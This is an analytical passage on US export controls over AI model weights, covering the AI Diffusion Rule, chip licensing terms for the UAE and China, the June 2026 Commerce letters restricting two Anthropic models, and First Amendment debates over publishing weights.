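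The duties appear in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR. Paragraph 7 barred a validated company from training a covered model outside the listed countries, even in part, and from renting out machines for such training to customers based outside those countries. Fine-tuning a covered model was allowed if it used no more than 25% of the operations in the model's original training, and customers anywhere could rent machines to run finished models. Under Paragraph 8, the company could store a covered model's weights outside the listed countries, or send them there, only if it used secure facilities owned or run by companies from the listed countries.

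A company that broke these terms risked losing its validated status and its supply of chips. Access to computing power therefore depended on how weights were handled, which is the basic structure of a weight-release condition. But the terms directly bound only the owner of the machines, and applied to a developer renting them only through whatever the owner wrote into its contract. The supplement also ends with an exemption under which none of its provisions would "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code."

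### Guarding the file

The three security paragraphs (14, 15 and 18) applied to validated data centers and to any other facility that received weights under the exception for allied companies.

Paragraph 14 set the general standard. A data center had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest approval level for cloud services that handle its unclassified data, along with nine additional controls. It had to classify advanced weights as highly sensitive, have procedures against the seizure of its chips, and detect tampering with hardware or software. The server area could not have windows. The site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.

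Paragraph 15 required the company to store the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. For every connection through which someone could reach the weights, even indirectly, the company had to work out the data rate that legitimate use required and block anything faster. If the permitted rate was high enough to extract all the weights within six months, the connection had to be a narrow, well-reviewed API.

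That limit is low, because a connection of only 127 kilobytes a second, slower than ordinary home internet, would transfer the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model in six months. Almost any useful connection to a model of this size would therefore have had to be a narrow API, so engineers could not have had a general-purpose login to the machines that held the file. Larger models would have allowed slightly faster connections.

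Paragraph 18 required the company to vet everyone with access to the data center or its systems. The company could not give unescorted access to anyone on US sanctions lists or anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country. Former employees of companies based in those countries needed extra vetting. The company also had to run a program to detect insiders who might help a thief.

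Unlike published security levels for model weights, these paragraphs prescribed controls without specifying what kind of attacker the controls had to stop. A company could therefore satisfy an assessor on every item and still have its weights stolen by a capable intelligence service.

The reporting duties for validated companies show what BIS expected to be able to check.

| Subject | What the company had to do | When |
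|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Obtain certification from an accredited outside assessor and make it available to BIS | Every year |
| Chips | Report numbers and types at each facility, including chips lost, damaged or resold | Twice a year |
| Customers | Give BIS a current list (national status only) | Twice a year |
| Failure to meet any requirement | Notify BIS | Whenever it happened |
| Records | Keep them for five years and open them to inspection | On request |

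The reporting system was strongest at counting chips, which is easier than tracking models and their weights. None of the regular reports listed the models that customers had trained or where the weights had gone, so BIS would have learned of a forbidden training run or transfer only from the company's own notice, an inspection or a tip.

### Red flag 28

Chip sales within the United States normally don't require a license that BIS could attach duties to, so BIS used its customer guidance to reach some US cloud providers. The guidance lists numbered "red flags", warning signs that should prompt a company to ask questions before going ahead with a deal. The AI Diffusion Rule added red flag 28.

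The new flag applied when a provider was about to supply computing power for training a covered model and the customer, or its ultimate parent, was based outside the listed countries. BIS saw a substantial risk that such a customer would export the trained weights to its home country without a license, and that the provider might then have aided and abetted the violation. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one.

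This moved the question about weights to the start of the deal, when the provider could still refuse, but unlike the 2024 proposal, it involved no routine report to the government. The provider had to rely on the customer's answer, and might not have known that the flag applied, because it can only estimate the largest model a customer could have trained. A customer could also lawfully answer that it would publish the model.

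Cloud companies in allied countries faced a stricter rule. To buy chips without a license, they had to certify that they would not rent them to customers based outside the listed countries for training covered models, unless BIS agreed. A provider in London therefore had to turn away an Indian developer that a provider in Virginia could have accepted after asking a question. If the Virginia provider had taken universal status to build data centers abroad, paragraph 7 as worded would have barred it from accepting the developer too, since the paragraph makes no exception for machines in the United States.

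### Why publication stayed legal

BIS applied the EAR's published exclusion, which covers public technology and software, to model weights too, so entry 4E091 did not cover published models. BIS also excluded closed models made from published ones with limited extra training, so that companies could adapt a published model to their own purposes without a license.

BIS also defended this on the merits. It knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The best published models were also less capable than the best closed ones, which BIS attributed partly to the published models' smaller training runs and partly to better methods that closed developers kept secret. BIS judged that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. With published models, small research groups could study safety and build defenses against cyberattacks, and small companies could make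 products that the leading developers lacked the expertise to build. Many of the best translation applications, for instance, came from small developers using these models.

The threshold for closed models also rose as the best published model improved, because BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a closed model if a better one was available for free. The entry excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. A developer could work out this threshold itself from BIS guidance, use a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a ruling.

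### A worked example

A hypothetical US company has a closed model called Heron, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Matching the best published model, Wren, takes 6 × 10^25 operations. That is below 10^26, so the ordinary threshold of 10^26 applies and Heron's weights are subject to export controls. The company can store them at a secure US-owned site in Brazil, but sending them to a Brazilian company would require a license that BIS would presumably refuse.

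Then another developer publishes Osprey, a much stronger model. Matching Osprey takes 4 × 10^26 operations. Heron was trained with fewer, so entry 4E091 no longer covers it, and the company can send the weights to its Brazilian customer without a license under that entry. A newer closed model trained with 6 × 10^26 operations would still be controlled.

The result changes if Osprey's developer has found a much more efficient training method, so that matching Osprey takes only 2 × 10^26 operations. Heron used more than that, so it stays controlled even if Osprey beats it on every benchmark. BIS said the exclusion was meant to free closed models less powerful than the best published one, but its test compares operations. Better training methods would have made operations a less reliable measure of how powerful a model is.

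Suppose a third company downloads Osprey, trains it further and keeps the result private. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit for additional training at 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. (*The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives the fixed figure as 2.5 × 10^25, which would not change the results here.) If matching Osprey takes 4 × 10^26 operations, the limit is 25% of that, or 10^26. A derivative with 8 × 10^25 additional operations is not controlled. One with 1.5 × 10^26 is over the limit, and its total of 5.5 × 10^26 is above the raised threshold, so its weights need a license.

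Before Osprey appeared, 25% of Wren's 6 × 10^25 operations was only 1.5 × 10^25, so the fixed limit of 2 × 10^25 applied. A private derivative of Wren with 3 × 10^25 additional operations would have exceeded that limit, even though its total of 9 × 10^25 would have been below the threshold for any control.

### Did the rule reward publication?

*The Open Weight Paradox*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the control on weights "largely symbolic." As written, the rule did treat wider release more leniently. A US developer that wanted to give Heron to one hospital group in Brazil would have faced a presumption of denial. But it could have posted the same file on a public website without asking permission, and the hospital group and any military laboratory in China could then have downloaded it.

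Few closed developers would have published for that reason. They earn money by charging for access, and an open release gives the product to their competitors. The rule also let them serve the hospital group through an API or from a secure US-owned site nearby. A release counts as published only if the public can get it and pass it on freely, so they could not have published in name only. Publishing an old model would not ordinarily have exempted a new one, because the threshold would have risen only to the old model's level.

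The incentive to publish would have been stronger for the São Paulo company. It could hardly send closed weights abroad, whether to a customer or to its own data center. If it wanted foreign users to run the model on their own machines, publishing the weights was the only way that needed no license. A developer already leaning toward open release, perhaps to win users from a market leader, would also have had another reason to publish. So the rule probably would have encouraged some publication, mostly by developers outside the allied countries and mostly of models behind the frontier.

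A more important weakness is that BIS could not have used this rule to stop a release it considered dangerous. Its case for the exclusion depended on published models staying well behind closed ones, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had nearly caught up on one measure by August 2025. BIS promised to monitor the risks, but it would have needed a new rule to act on them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) argues that China's support for open weights exploits the absence of any US legal tools for regulating published weights.

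There is a reasonable case for BIS's decision not to control published weights. The control was aimed at theft and secret transfers, which give a rival a capability that the public and defenders lack. Publication gives everyone that capability and lets governments and independent researchers examine the model. This argument is persuasive for models of moderate ability, but much weaker for a model that could help a small group make a biological weapon, which was one of the dangers BIS cited in the same document.

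### The case against the rule, and its end

The Trump administration rejected the whole framework. In May 2025, the Commerce Department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with regulatory requirements and undermined US diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

The country list helps explain the diplomatic complaint. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on it, so Poland, Portugal and 15 others faced caps that France and Germany did not. BIS had chosen countries whose governments had measures against the diversion of technology and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A government left off the list could have its cap doubled if it gave suitable assurances.

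The rule also burdened companies. A data center owner seeking validated status had to pass a federal-grade security assessment, count its chips twice a year and announce new sites six months ahead. BIS also cut the usual license term for advanced chips from four years to one. BIS argued that the heaviest requirements fell on the largest buyers, while small orders and API access continued much as before. It also argued that a staged release would give governments time to understand each generation of models before the weights spread.

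The two administrations disagreed about what keeps the United States ahead in innovation. BIS under Biden accepted that US developers would need large clusters abroad and let them put up to half of their computing power there, but it wanted the largest training runs to stay in the United States and allied countries. The Trump administration put more emphasis on getting US technology adopted abroad. Most of this dispute concerned the chip caps. BIS could have dropped the caps and kept the control on model weights, which affected far fewer companies.

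On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. Nobody would have had to comply with the security paragraphs until January 2026. BIS therefore never enforced the provisions on weights, so nobody knows how many developers would have applied for licenses, whether the security duties would have stopped a theft, or whether the exclusion would have led anyone to publish weights.

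The rule itself was not formally rescinded. The docket of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) shows 67 public comments and a new project title beginning with "Rescinding". BIS sent a follow-up rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The published plan had been to rescind only "portions" of the framework.

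Companies had to decide how far to follow a regulation that was legally in force but that officials had orders not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury calls these risk-based decisions. At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the May 2025 announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the promise not to enforce the regulation was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion.

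Miller & Chevalier (2026) reported that BIS planned to complete the formal rescission by September 30, 2026, the end of the fiscal year.

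## Chip licenses negotiated for the United Arab Emirates and China

After abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration negotiated over chips one country at a time. The United Arab Emirates committed to invest in American data centers. For China, BIS wrote a licensing policy in January 2026 that requires many assurances about chips and customers, and one about model weights. A Chinese cloud company that buys the chips must promise, through the seller, not to pass weights trained on those chips to undisclosed recipients. Neither country's published terms mention open release.

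### What the Emirates offered

BIS has required licenses for advanced chips going to the Emirates since 2023. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, Lennart Heim explained that Microsoft needed a separate license for each shipment to a data center there. G42, an Emirati AI company that wanted to import its own chips, did too. Each application let BIS ask for something in return.

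In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. To try to settle the US government's concerns in advance, the two companies gave it and the Emirati government assurances about security and responsible use, in an agreement the companies described as binding. They have not published the full text, so the public cannot check whether it includes requirements for how G42 stores or shares model weights.

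The United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. In November 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it had approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to the Emirati company G42, provided it met security and reporting requirements. Commerce did not publish those requirements in detail.

More is known about the investment terms. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, recent licenses for Nvidia and the chip company Cerebras required the Emirates to invest one dollar in US AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent on their own. This is a press account of confidential licenses, but the government has confirmed part of it. BIS wrote in a July 2026 release, collected in its *News and Updates* (2026), that the Emirates had reaffirmed a commitment to make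 "matching investments" in US infrastructure. BIS did not give a ratio or say whether the licenses contain the commitment.

Tom's Hardware calculates that the same term would double the price of chips for buyers in other countries. That overstates the cost, because a buyer who invests in a US data center owns part of it and may earn a return. The buyer still needs twice the capital. The investment doesn't affect what the buyer trains or what it does with the results.

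### From licenses to a list of approved buyers

In July 2026, BIS stopped requiring licenses for the most important Emirati buyers. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) still requires a license for advanced chips going to the Emirates unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list covers Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight US companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not qualify just because they are linked to the government.

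Other companies can apply to join. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS reviews applications based on US security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply with the rules and its record of doing so. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply under the same process as other companies.

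The rule imposes no duties on storing, transferring or publishing weights. A listed company could train a model on imported chips in Abu Dhabi and publish its weights without breaking any term of its approval. Listed companies also need no license, which is where a duty on weights would usually appear. BIS could still use the list as leverage by refusing to add a company or by limiting what it may receive, but the published criteria do not include how the company handles weights.

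Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a November 2026 rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on weights. The rule also requires a license for chips going to the Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

| Emirati term | What it concerns | How the public knows of it |
|---|---|---|
| Assurances from Microsoft and G42 (2024) | Security and responsible use; details confidential | Company announcements |
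| Security and reporting duties for G42 (2025) | Details confidential | Commerce announcement |
| Matching investment in US infrastructure | Money | BIS confirms the commitment; the one-for-one ratio comes from the press |
| License-free chips only for approved recipients and end users | Users | Published rule |
| Expiry of G42's and Core42's approval in April 2027 | Users | Published rule |
| Storing, transferring or publishing weights | Weights | No published term |

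### The plan to extend the bargain to other countries

In early March 2026, reporters described a draft regulation that would have applied a similar bargain to chip buyers worldwide, including in allied countries. According to Tom's Hardware, the draft set tiers by the number of GB300 chips. Orders of up to 1,000 chips would go through a quick approval process. Buyers placing larger orders would need clearance from the Commerce Department before applying for a license, would have to disclose their business activities, and might face on-site inspections by US officials. An operator planning a cluster of 200,000 or more chips in one country would have to invest in US AI infrastructure, and its government would have to negotiate security assurances with Washington.

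A GB300 performs roughly 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so about 13,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. A developer could therefore have trained a frontier model in the middle tier without any investment or agreement between governments. Inspectors visiting such a site could have asked how it protected weights, but the press accounts mention no duty to protect them and no limit on publishing them.

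Commerce confirmed that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach it had used in the Middle East. It denied that this meant a return to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous." The plan was the follow-up rule BIS had sent for review in February. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) dates the rule's withdrawal to March 13, and Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* quotes an official who said it had only ever been a draft. The November rule was narrower and added license requirements for a few named countries, including the Emirates.

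### What sellers must certify for China

President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, an Nvidia chip that computes about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect. The agency used to presume that it would refuse such sales, but it now considers each application for an H200-class chip on its merits if the seller supplies a set of certifications. Chinese-owned data centers outside China still face a presumption of denial.

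| What the seller must certify or supply | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| An independent US laboratory has confirmed the chip's specifications, testing samples from every shipment | Chips |
| Exports of the product to China, in total computing power, are no more than half of what US customers have received | Chips |
| The sale will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from US customers | Chips |
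| The buyer's site has physical security, which the seller describes | Chips |
| Military, intelligence and weapons users will not get the chips or remote access to them | Users |
| The buyer screens its customers, by a procedure the seller submits to BIS | Users |
| The buyer has named its intended remote customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places | Users |
| If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers will transfer weights trained on the chips without disclosure or authorization | Weights |
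| If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers will give barred users remote access to algorithms trained on the chips | Users |

Trump also imposed a payment through a separate proclamation. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains how it works. The chips are made in Taiwan but must enter the United States for laboratory testing, and the government then charges a 25% import tariff on them. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the testing requirement may also be a way to collect what is in effect an export fee.

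CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s and that 85% of those sold outside China, or 1.7 million, had gone to US customers. The volume limit allows half that number, or 850,000 chips. Including AMD's equivalent chip brings the total to about 890,000. At the rate used earlier for H100s, 850,000 chips could complete about 26 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each in 90 days. The seller's promises about users and weights would have to hold for all of these chips.

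### The promise about weights

The H200 rule attaches a promise about model weights to the sale of chips, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights themselves. The H200 rule sets no threshold, so as written it covers small models as well as frontier ones. Of the published US terms for the UAE and China, this promise is the closest to a weight-release condition.

The promise applies only if the buyer or end user rents out computing power, in which case it covers both the cloud company and its customers. Oddly, it would cover weights that DeepSeek trained on H200s rented from Alibaba's cloud, but not weights it trained on H200s it bought for its own use and did not rent out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* names both companies among the most likely buyers.

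Lawyers and analysts have summarized the promise about model weights differently. BIS wrote that weights may not go to any end user "not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization from BIS." Read strictly, this wording requires both a disclosed recipient and BIS's permission. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, describes a commitment against undisclosed transfers, which suggests that disclosure is enough. It also applies the commitment to customers that provide "AI as a Service", which could include companies selling only access to a finished model. The Council on Foreign Relations lists a certification that weights will not be transferred and mentions no exceptions.

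It is also unclear whether the promise covers open release. Alibaba runs a cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models. If it trained a new Qwen model on H200s and posted the weights online, it would be giving them to thousands of people it never named to BIS, which fits the ordinary meaning of an undisclosed transfer. But a transfer to an "end user" suggests delivery to a particular recipient, and BIS had expressly protected publication only a year earlier. If BIS had wanted to stop the main way Chinese developers distribute their models, it would probably have mentioned publication.

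BIS could require a chip buyer to keep weights private even if it could not control those weights after publication. The EAR's exclusion for published material determines whether the weights are subject to the regulations, but the buyer's promise is a condition of getting the chips, which certainly are subject to them. The promise's wording clearly covers giving a private copy to an undisclosed company and only arguably covers open release. A cautious seller would have to ask BIS whether it means to cover open release before certifying anything on behalf of a developer that publishes its models.

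The term does not protect the weights from theft. The seller must describe physical security at the buyer's site, but BIS set no standard for it and required no encryption, access limits or reports of stolen weights. By comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule would have required a data center with validated status to limit the speed of every connection to the weights.

The ban on remote access to algorithms might partly fill another gap. A Chinese cloud company would violate it by offering the military online access to a model trained on H200s, even without transferring the weights. But if the company published the model, a military laboratory could download it and run it on its own machines, which is not remote access in the ordinary sense. The rule forbids providing access "directly or indirectly", so BIS could argue that publication counts, though that would be a strained reading.

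### How BIS checks a promise

Enforcement starts when the seller files the buyer's statements and its own certifications with BIS, which can compare them with sales records, company registers and intelligence. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the certifications by any method it considered appropriate.

After delivery, BIS can carry out an end-use check, in which officials visit the recipient to see whether the goods are where the license allows and are being used for the stated purpose. BIS has an export control officer in the Emirates who works with local authorities. In China, US officials need the Ministry of Commerce's cooperation to visit a company, so a surprise inspection is unlikely.

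On a site visit, an inspector can check the chips by counting servers and comparing serial numbers with the license. But the machines look the same whether the weights trained on them have stayed in the building or gone to another company. To check the promise about weights, the inspector would need records of file transfers, which the cloud company would supply. The H200 rule does not require buyers to report what models they or their customers have trained.

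BIS also has few resources for the job. Mayer Brown reports that BIS's 2026 budget includes at least $10 million more for enforcement. On ChinaTalk, Heim put the price of a data center chip at roughly $30,000. At that price, 850,000 H200s would sell for about $25 billion. The extra money is about 0.04% of the value of the sales that BIS might have to monitor under this one policy. On the same podcast, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organization RAND, compared checking every data center without a baseline record of where the chips are to finding "a needle in a haystack."

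Three recent settlements listed by BIS show what happens when the agency does build a case:

| Company | What it shipped without a license | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | $45 million of chip design tools, to parties tied to Chinese military supercomputers | 2015 to 2020 | $95 million, July 2025 |
| Applied Materials | $126 million of chipmaking equipment, to a listed company in China | 2021 and 2022 | $252 million, February 2026 |
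| Bosch | $72 million of sensors and software, to Huawei | 2020 to 2024 | $36 million, June 2026 |

The fines are large. Applied Materials paid twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. Bosch paid half, after reporting itself and cooperating. But in all three cases BIS punished shipments made without a license, and a broken promise about model weights would be harder to prove. Illegal shipments leave invoices and delivery records that investigators can demand from the exporter, but a Chinese cloud company can copy a file to another company without the American seller knowing.

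BIS also took years to reach each settlement. Applied Materials paid more than three years after its last illegal shipment, and Cadence nearly five. That delay is tolerable when the offense involves equipment that stays useful for a decade, but the recipient of wrongly transferred model weights would have had the full benefit of the model long before BIS imposed a fine.

The legal basis for a fine is also uncertain. A seller breaks the EAR if it certifies something it knows to be false, but a buyer may sincerely promise to keep weights private and change its mind a year later. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Commerce has few ways to prove that any of the certifications is knowingly false. BIS could avoid this problem by making the promise a condition of each license, so that breaking it later would itself be a violation. BIS does not publish individual licenses, so the public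 cannot tell whether it has done this.

CNAS calls the safeguards in the H200 policy "almost entirely unenforceable." Its evidence is mostly about who uses the chips. Companies can move chips around inside China, and Huawei probably obtained nearly three million chips through a front company, Sophgo. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly concludes that the United States cannot feasibly control who uses the chips or for what. CNAS suggests that software that verifies a chip's location could help, and Nvidia has reportedly developed some. This software would reveal a smuggled chip but not a copied model.

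CNAS points out that Chinese law requires companies to help the military and security services, so a cloud company cannot credibly promise to refuse them. This applies at least as strongly to model weights. If the state asked for a model's weights, the company would have to break either Chinese law or its promise to an American supplier, and it would almost certainly break the promise.

### Refusing the next shipment

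A government that cannot easily fine a foreign buyer can still refuse to sell it more chips. Whether this threat works depends on what the buyer stands to lose and how likely it is to lose it:

expected loss = chance of detection × chance that the government acts × value of future chips

In an invented example, future chip shipments are worth $10 billion to a data center company. If the company thinks Washington has a 20% chance of detecting a secret transfer of weights, and a 25% chance of cutting off supply after detecting one, its expected loss is $500 million. The threat of a cutoff can therefore be weak even when the buyer badly wants more chips. An open release would almost certainly be detected, so the expected loss rises to about $2.5 billion. The threat would deter publication much better than secret copying, yet no published term in either country clearly forbids publication.

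The Emirates depend on a continued supply of chips because a data center with today's chips falls behind within a few years. G42 must also either become a US company or satisfy BIS again by a fixed date in April 2027. Washington has some power over chips that are already installed, too. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the November rule, a foreign data center needs new authorization if it later starts giving companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. This requirement does not cover a change in what happens to the weights.

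Carrying out the threat would also harm the United States. American companies own or supply many of the data centers planned for the Emirates, and Emirati money is helping to build others in the United States. BIS justified the July 2026 rule partly by the Emirates' support for US military operations. The US government might accept damage to these relationships if G42 shipped chips to the Chinese military, but it is much less likely to do so if one company gave another a copy of a model, especially when it has never publicly told the Emirates that this is forbidden.

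A refusal would also come after the weights that prompted it had been transferred. The threat of refusal can deter a transfer only if the buyer knows in advance which transfers would trigger it.

A supplier's threat to refuse chips is weaker in China because the government is already restricting purchases. According to CNAS, Chinese customs officials had reportedly told their agents by mid-January 2026 that H200s could not enter the country, while other officials advised companies to buy them only when necessary. Beijing wants its companies to move to Chinese chips as soon as those are good enough. A refusal would still hurt Chinese AI developers for now, since they want Nvidia's chips and have called the shortage their main obstacle, but the threat will weaken further as Chinese factories catch up.

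## The June 2026 license letters to Anthropic and the law on restricting weights

In June 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on two finished Anthropic models, a faster way to influence a developer than refusing its next shipment of chips. The controls took effect within hours because the models ran on Anthropic's own servers. The same order would have achieved little if the weights had already been published. The US government would have to act before publication, and any law that let it do so would face a serious constitutional challenge.

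### What happened in June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a license to export or transfer its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreign employees in its US offices.

The Anthropic letter was an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a license for a specific item or transaction. BIS does not have to publish these letters. According to National Law Review, BIS used one in April 2025 to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and the only public record was a securities filing in which Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe the Anthropic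 letter as the first US export control applied to an AI model instead of chips. The AI Diffusion Rule had included a control on weights, but BIS never enforced it.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the report to an Amazon researcher and says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it to the government.

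Anthropic thought the evidence was weak. By its account, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the letter contained no details that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's account. The company still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

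On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 without a license. More than 100 American institutions got the model back, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Fable returned on July 1 with additional safeguards, 19 days after the shutdown, while Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions. In the same period, OpenAI reportedly agreed to give the government the right to approve some of its customers.

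Commerce published none of this in the Federal Register. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the first letter and did not need to.

### Is access to a model an export?

Commerce gave two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

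The second ground is a poor match for an order that covered every foreign person, because a hospital in Japan needed a license on the same terms as a Chinese military laboratory. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it found no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide license requirement.

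Lawyers also doubted that anything had been exported. Users of a hosted model never receive its weights. The EAR's definition of an export to a foreign national inside the United States requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release. The definition also excludes object code, the machine-readable version of a program, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it.

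Commerce's best reply is that access to a model can give away some of what its weights contain through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review argues that if the chance of reverse engineering does not make object code a release, the chance of distillation should not make access one. This is a good reading of the regulations but a less convincing description of the danger, because Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of extracting its models' abilities through distillation.

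The word "technology" was a further problem, because in export law it means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter named no such item. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer from a model could qualify if it helped someone make a controlled product, but Commerce had restricted the models as a whole. BIS had also advised cloud companies for years that remote access was not an export, and a bill to give it the power to control remote access was still pending in Congress.

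On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to overturn the order. Anthropic had complied at once, so the legal doubts did not delay the shutdown.

These doubts are much weaker when weights are transferred. Harvard Law Review accepts that giving a foreign employee access to weights is probably a release of technology. A letter requiring a license before Anthropic sent a copy of Fable's weights to a foreign company would therefore have a firmer legal basis than the letter Commerce sent. The government could in effect limit transfers after training, without a contract or control over the chips.

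### The same letter after an open release

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights a few days before the letter arrived, it could have shut down its own service but not the copies others had already downloaded. BIS could also have written to hosting sites and cloud companies, but each letter would have reached only one more company.

The letter would also have lost much of its legal basis, because section 744.22(b) applies only to items subject to the EAR, and published software is generally excluded. The government also could not have negotiated the outcome it reached on July 1, because Anthropic could add safeguards to a hosted model before switching it back on but could not have added them to copies on other people's machines.

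The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on June 13, the day after the letter. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the market's reply. Z.ai could not have trained the model in a day, so the letter could have affected only the release's timing and marketing. Still, the release shows how little capability the letter could keep from foreign customers. US government evaluators judged GLM-5.2 roughly equal to an American model released about six months earlier. A foreign customer who lost Fable could download GLM-5.2 and run it without anyone's permission.

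Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The last chokepoint the developer controls for a given model is the moment before publication.

BIS has some precedent for controlling files that anyone can download. Since 2020, the EAR have covered certain files that let a 3D printer or machine tool produce a gun, even after someone posts them online. BIS could try to write a similar rule for weights, but it would have to defend that rule under the First Amendment.

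### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights mainly serve as instructions for machines. Nobody can learn what an author thinks by reading a trillion numbers, so on this view a ban on publishing weights regulates a product rather than speech.

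An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite position, arguing that a language model has a claim to count as "pure speech" and receive the strongest constitutional protection because it is a model of human expression, built out of human expression. A more practical argument for the same position is that researchers study weights to find out how models work, and need to share them so that others can check the results. The file communicates something to those readers, at least.

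A First Amendment argument against restricting weights can also rest on the model's output. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and that the government should not decide what a model may tell people. If he is right, a ban on publishing weights restricts a tool that people use to write and get information, as a ban on selling printing presses would. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that much of this output is not a message from one person to another. For example, ChatGPT may rank Paul above the other Beatles even when the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree. The essay still accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

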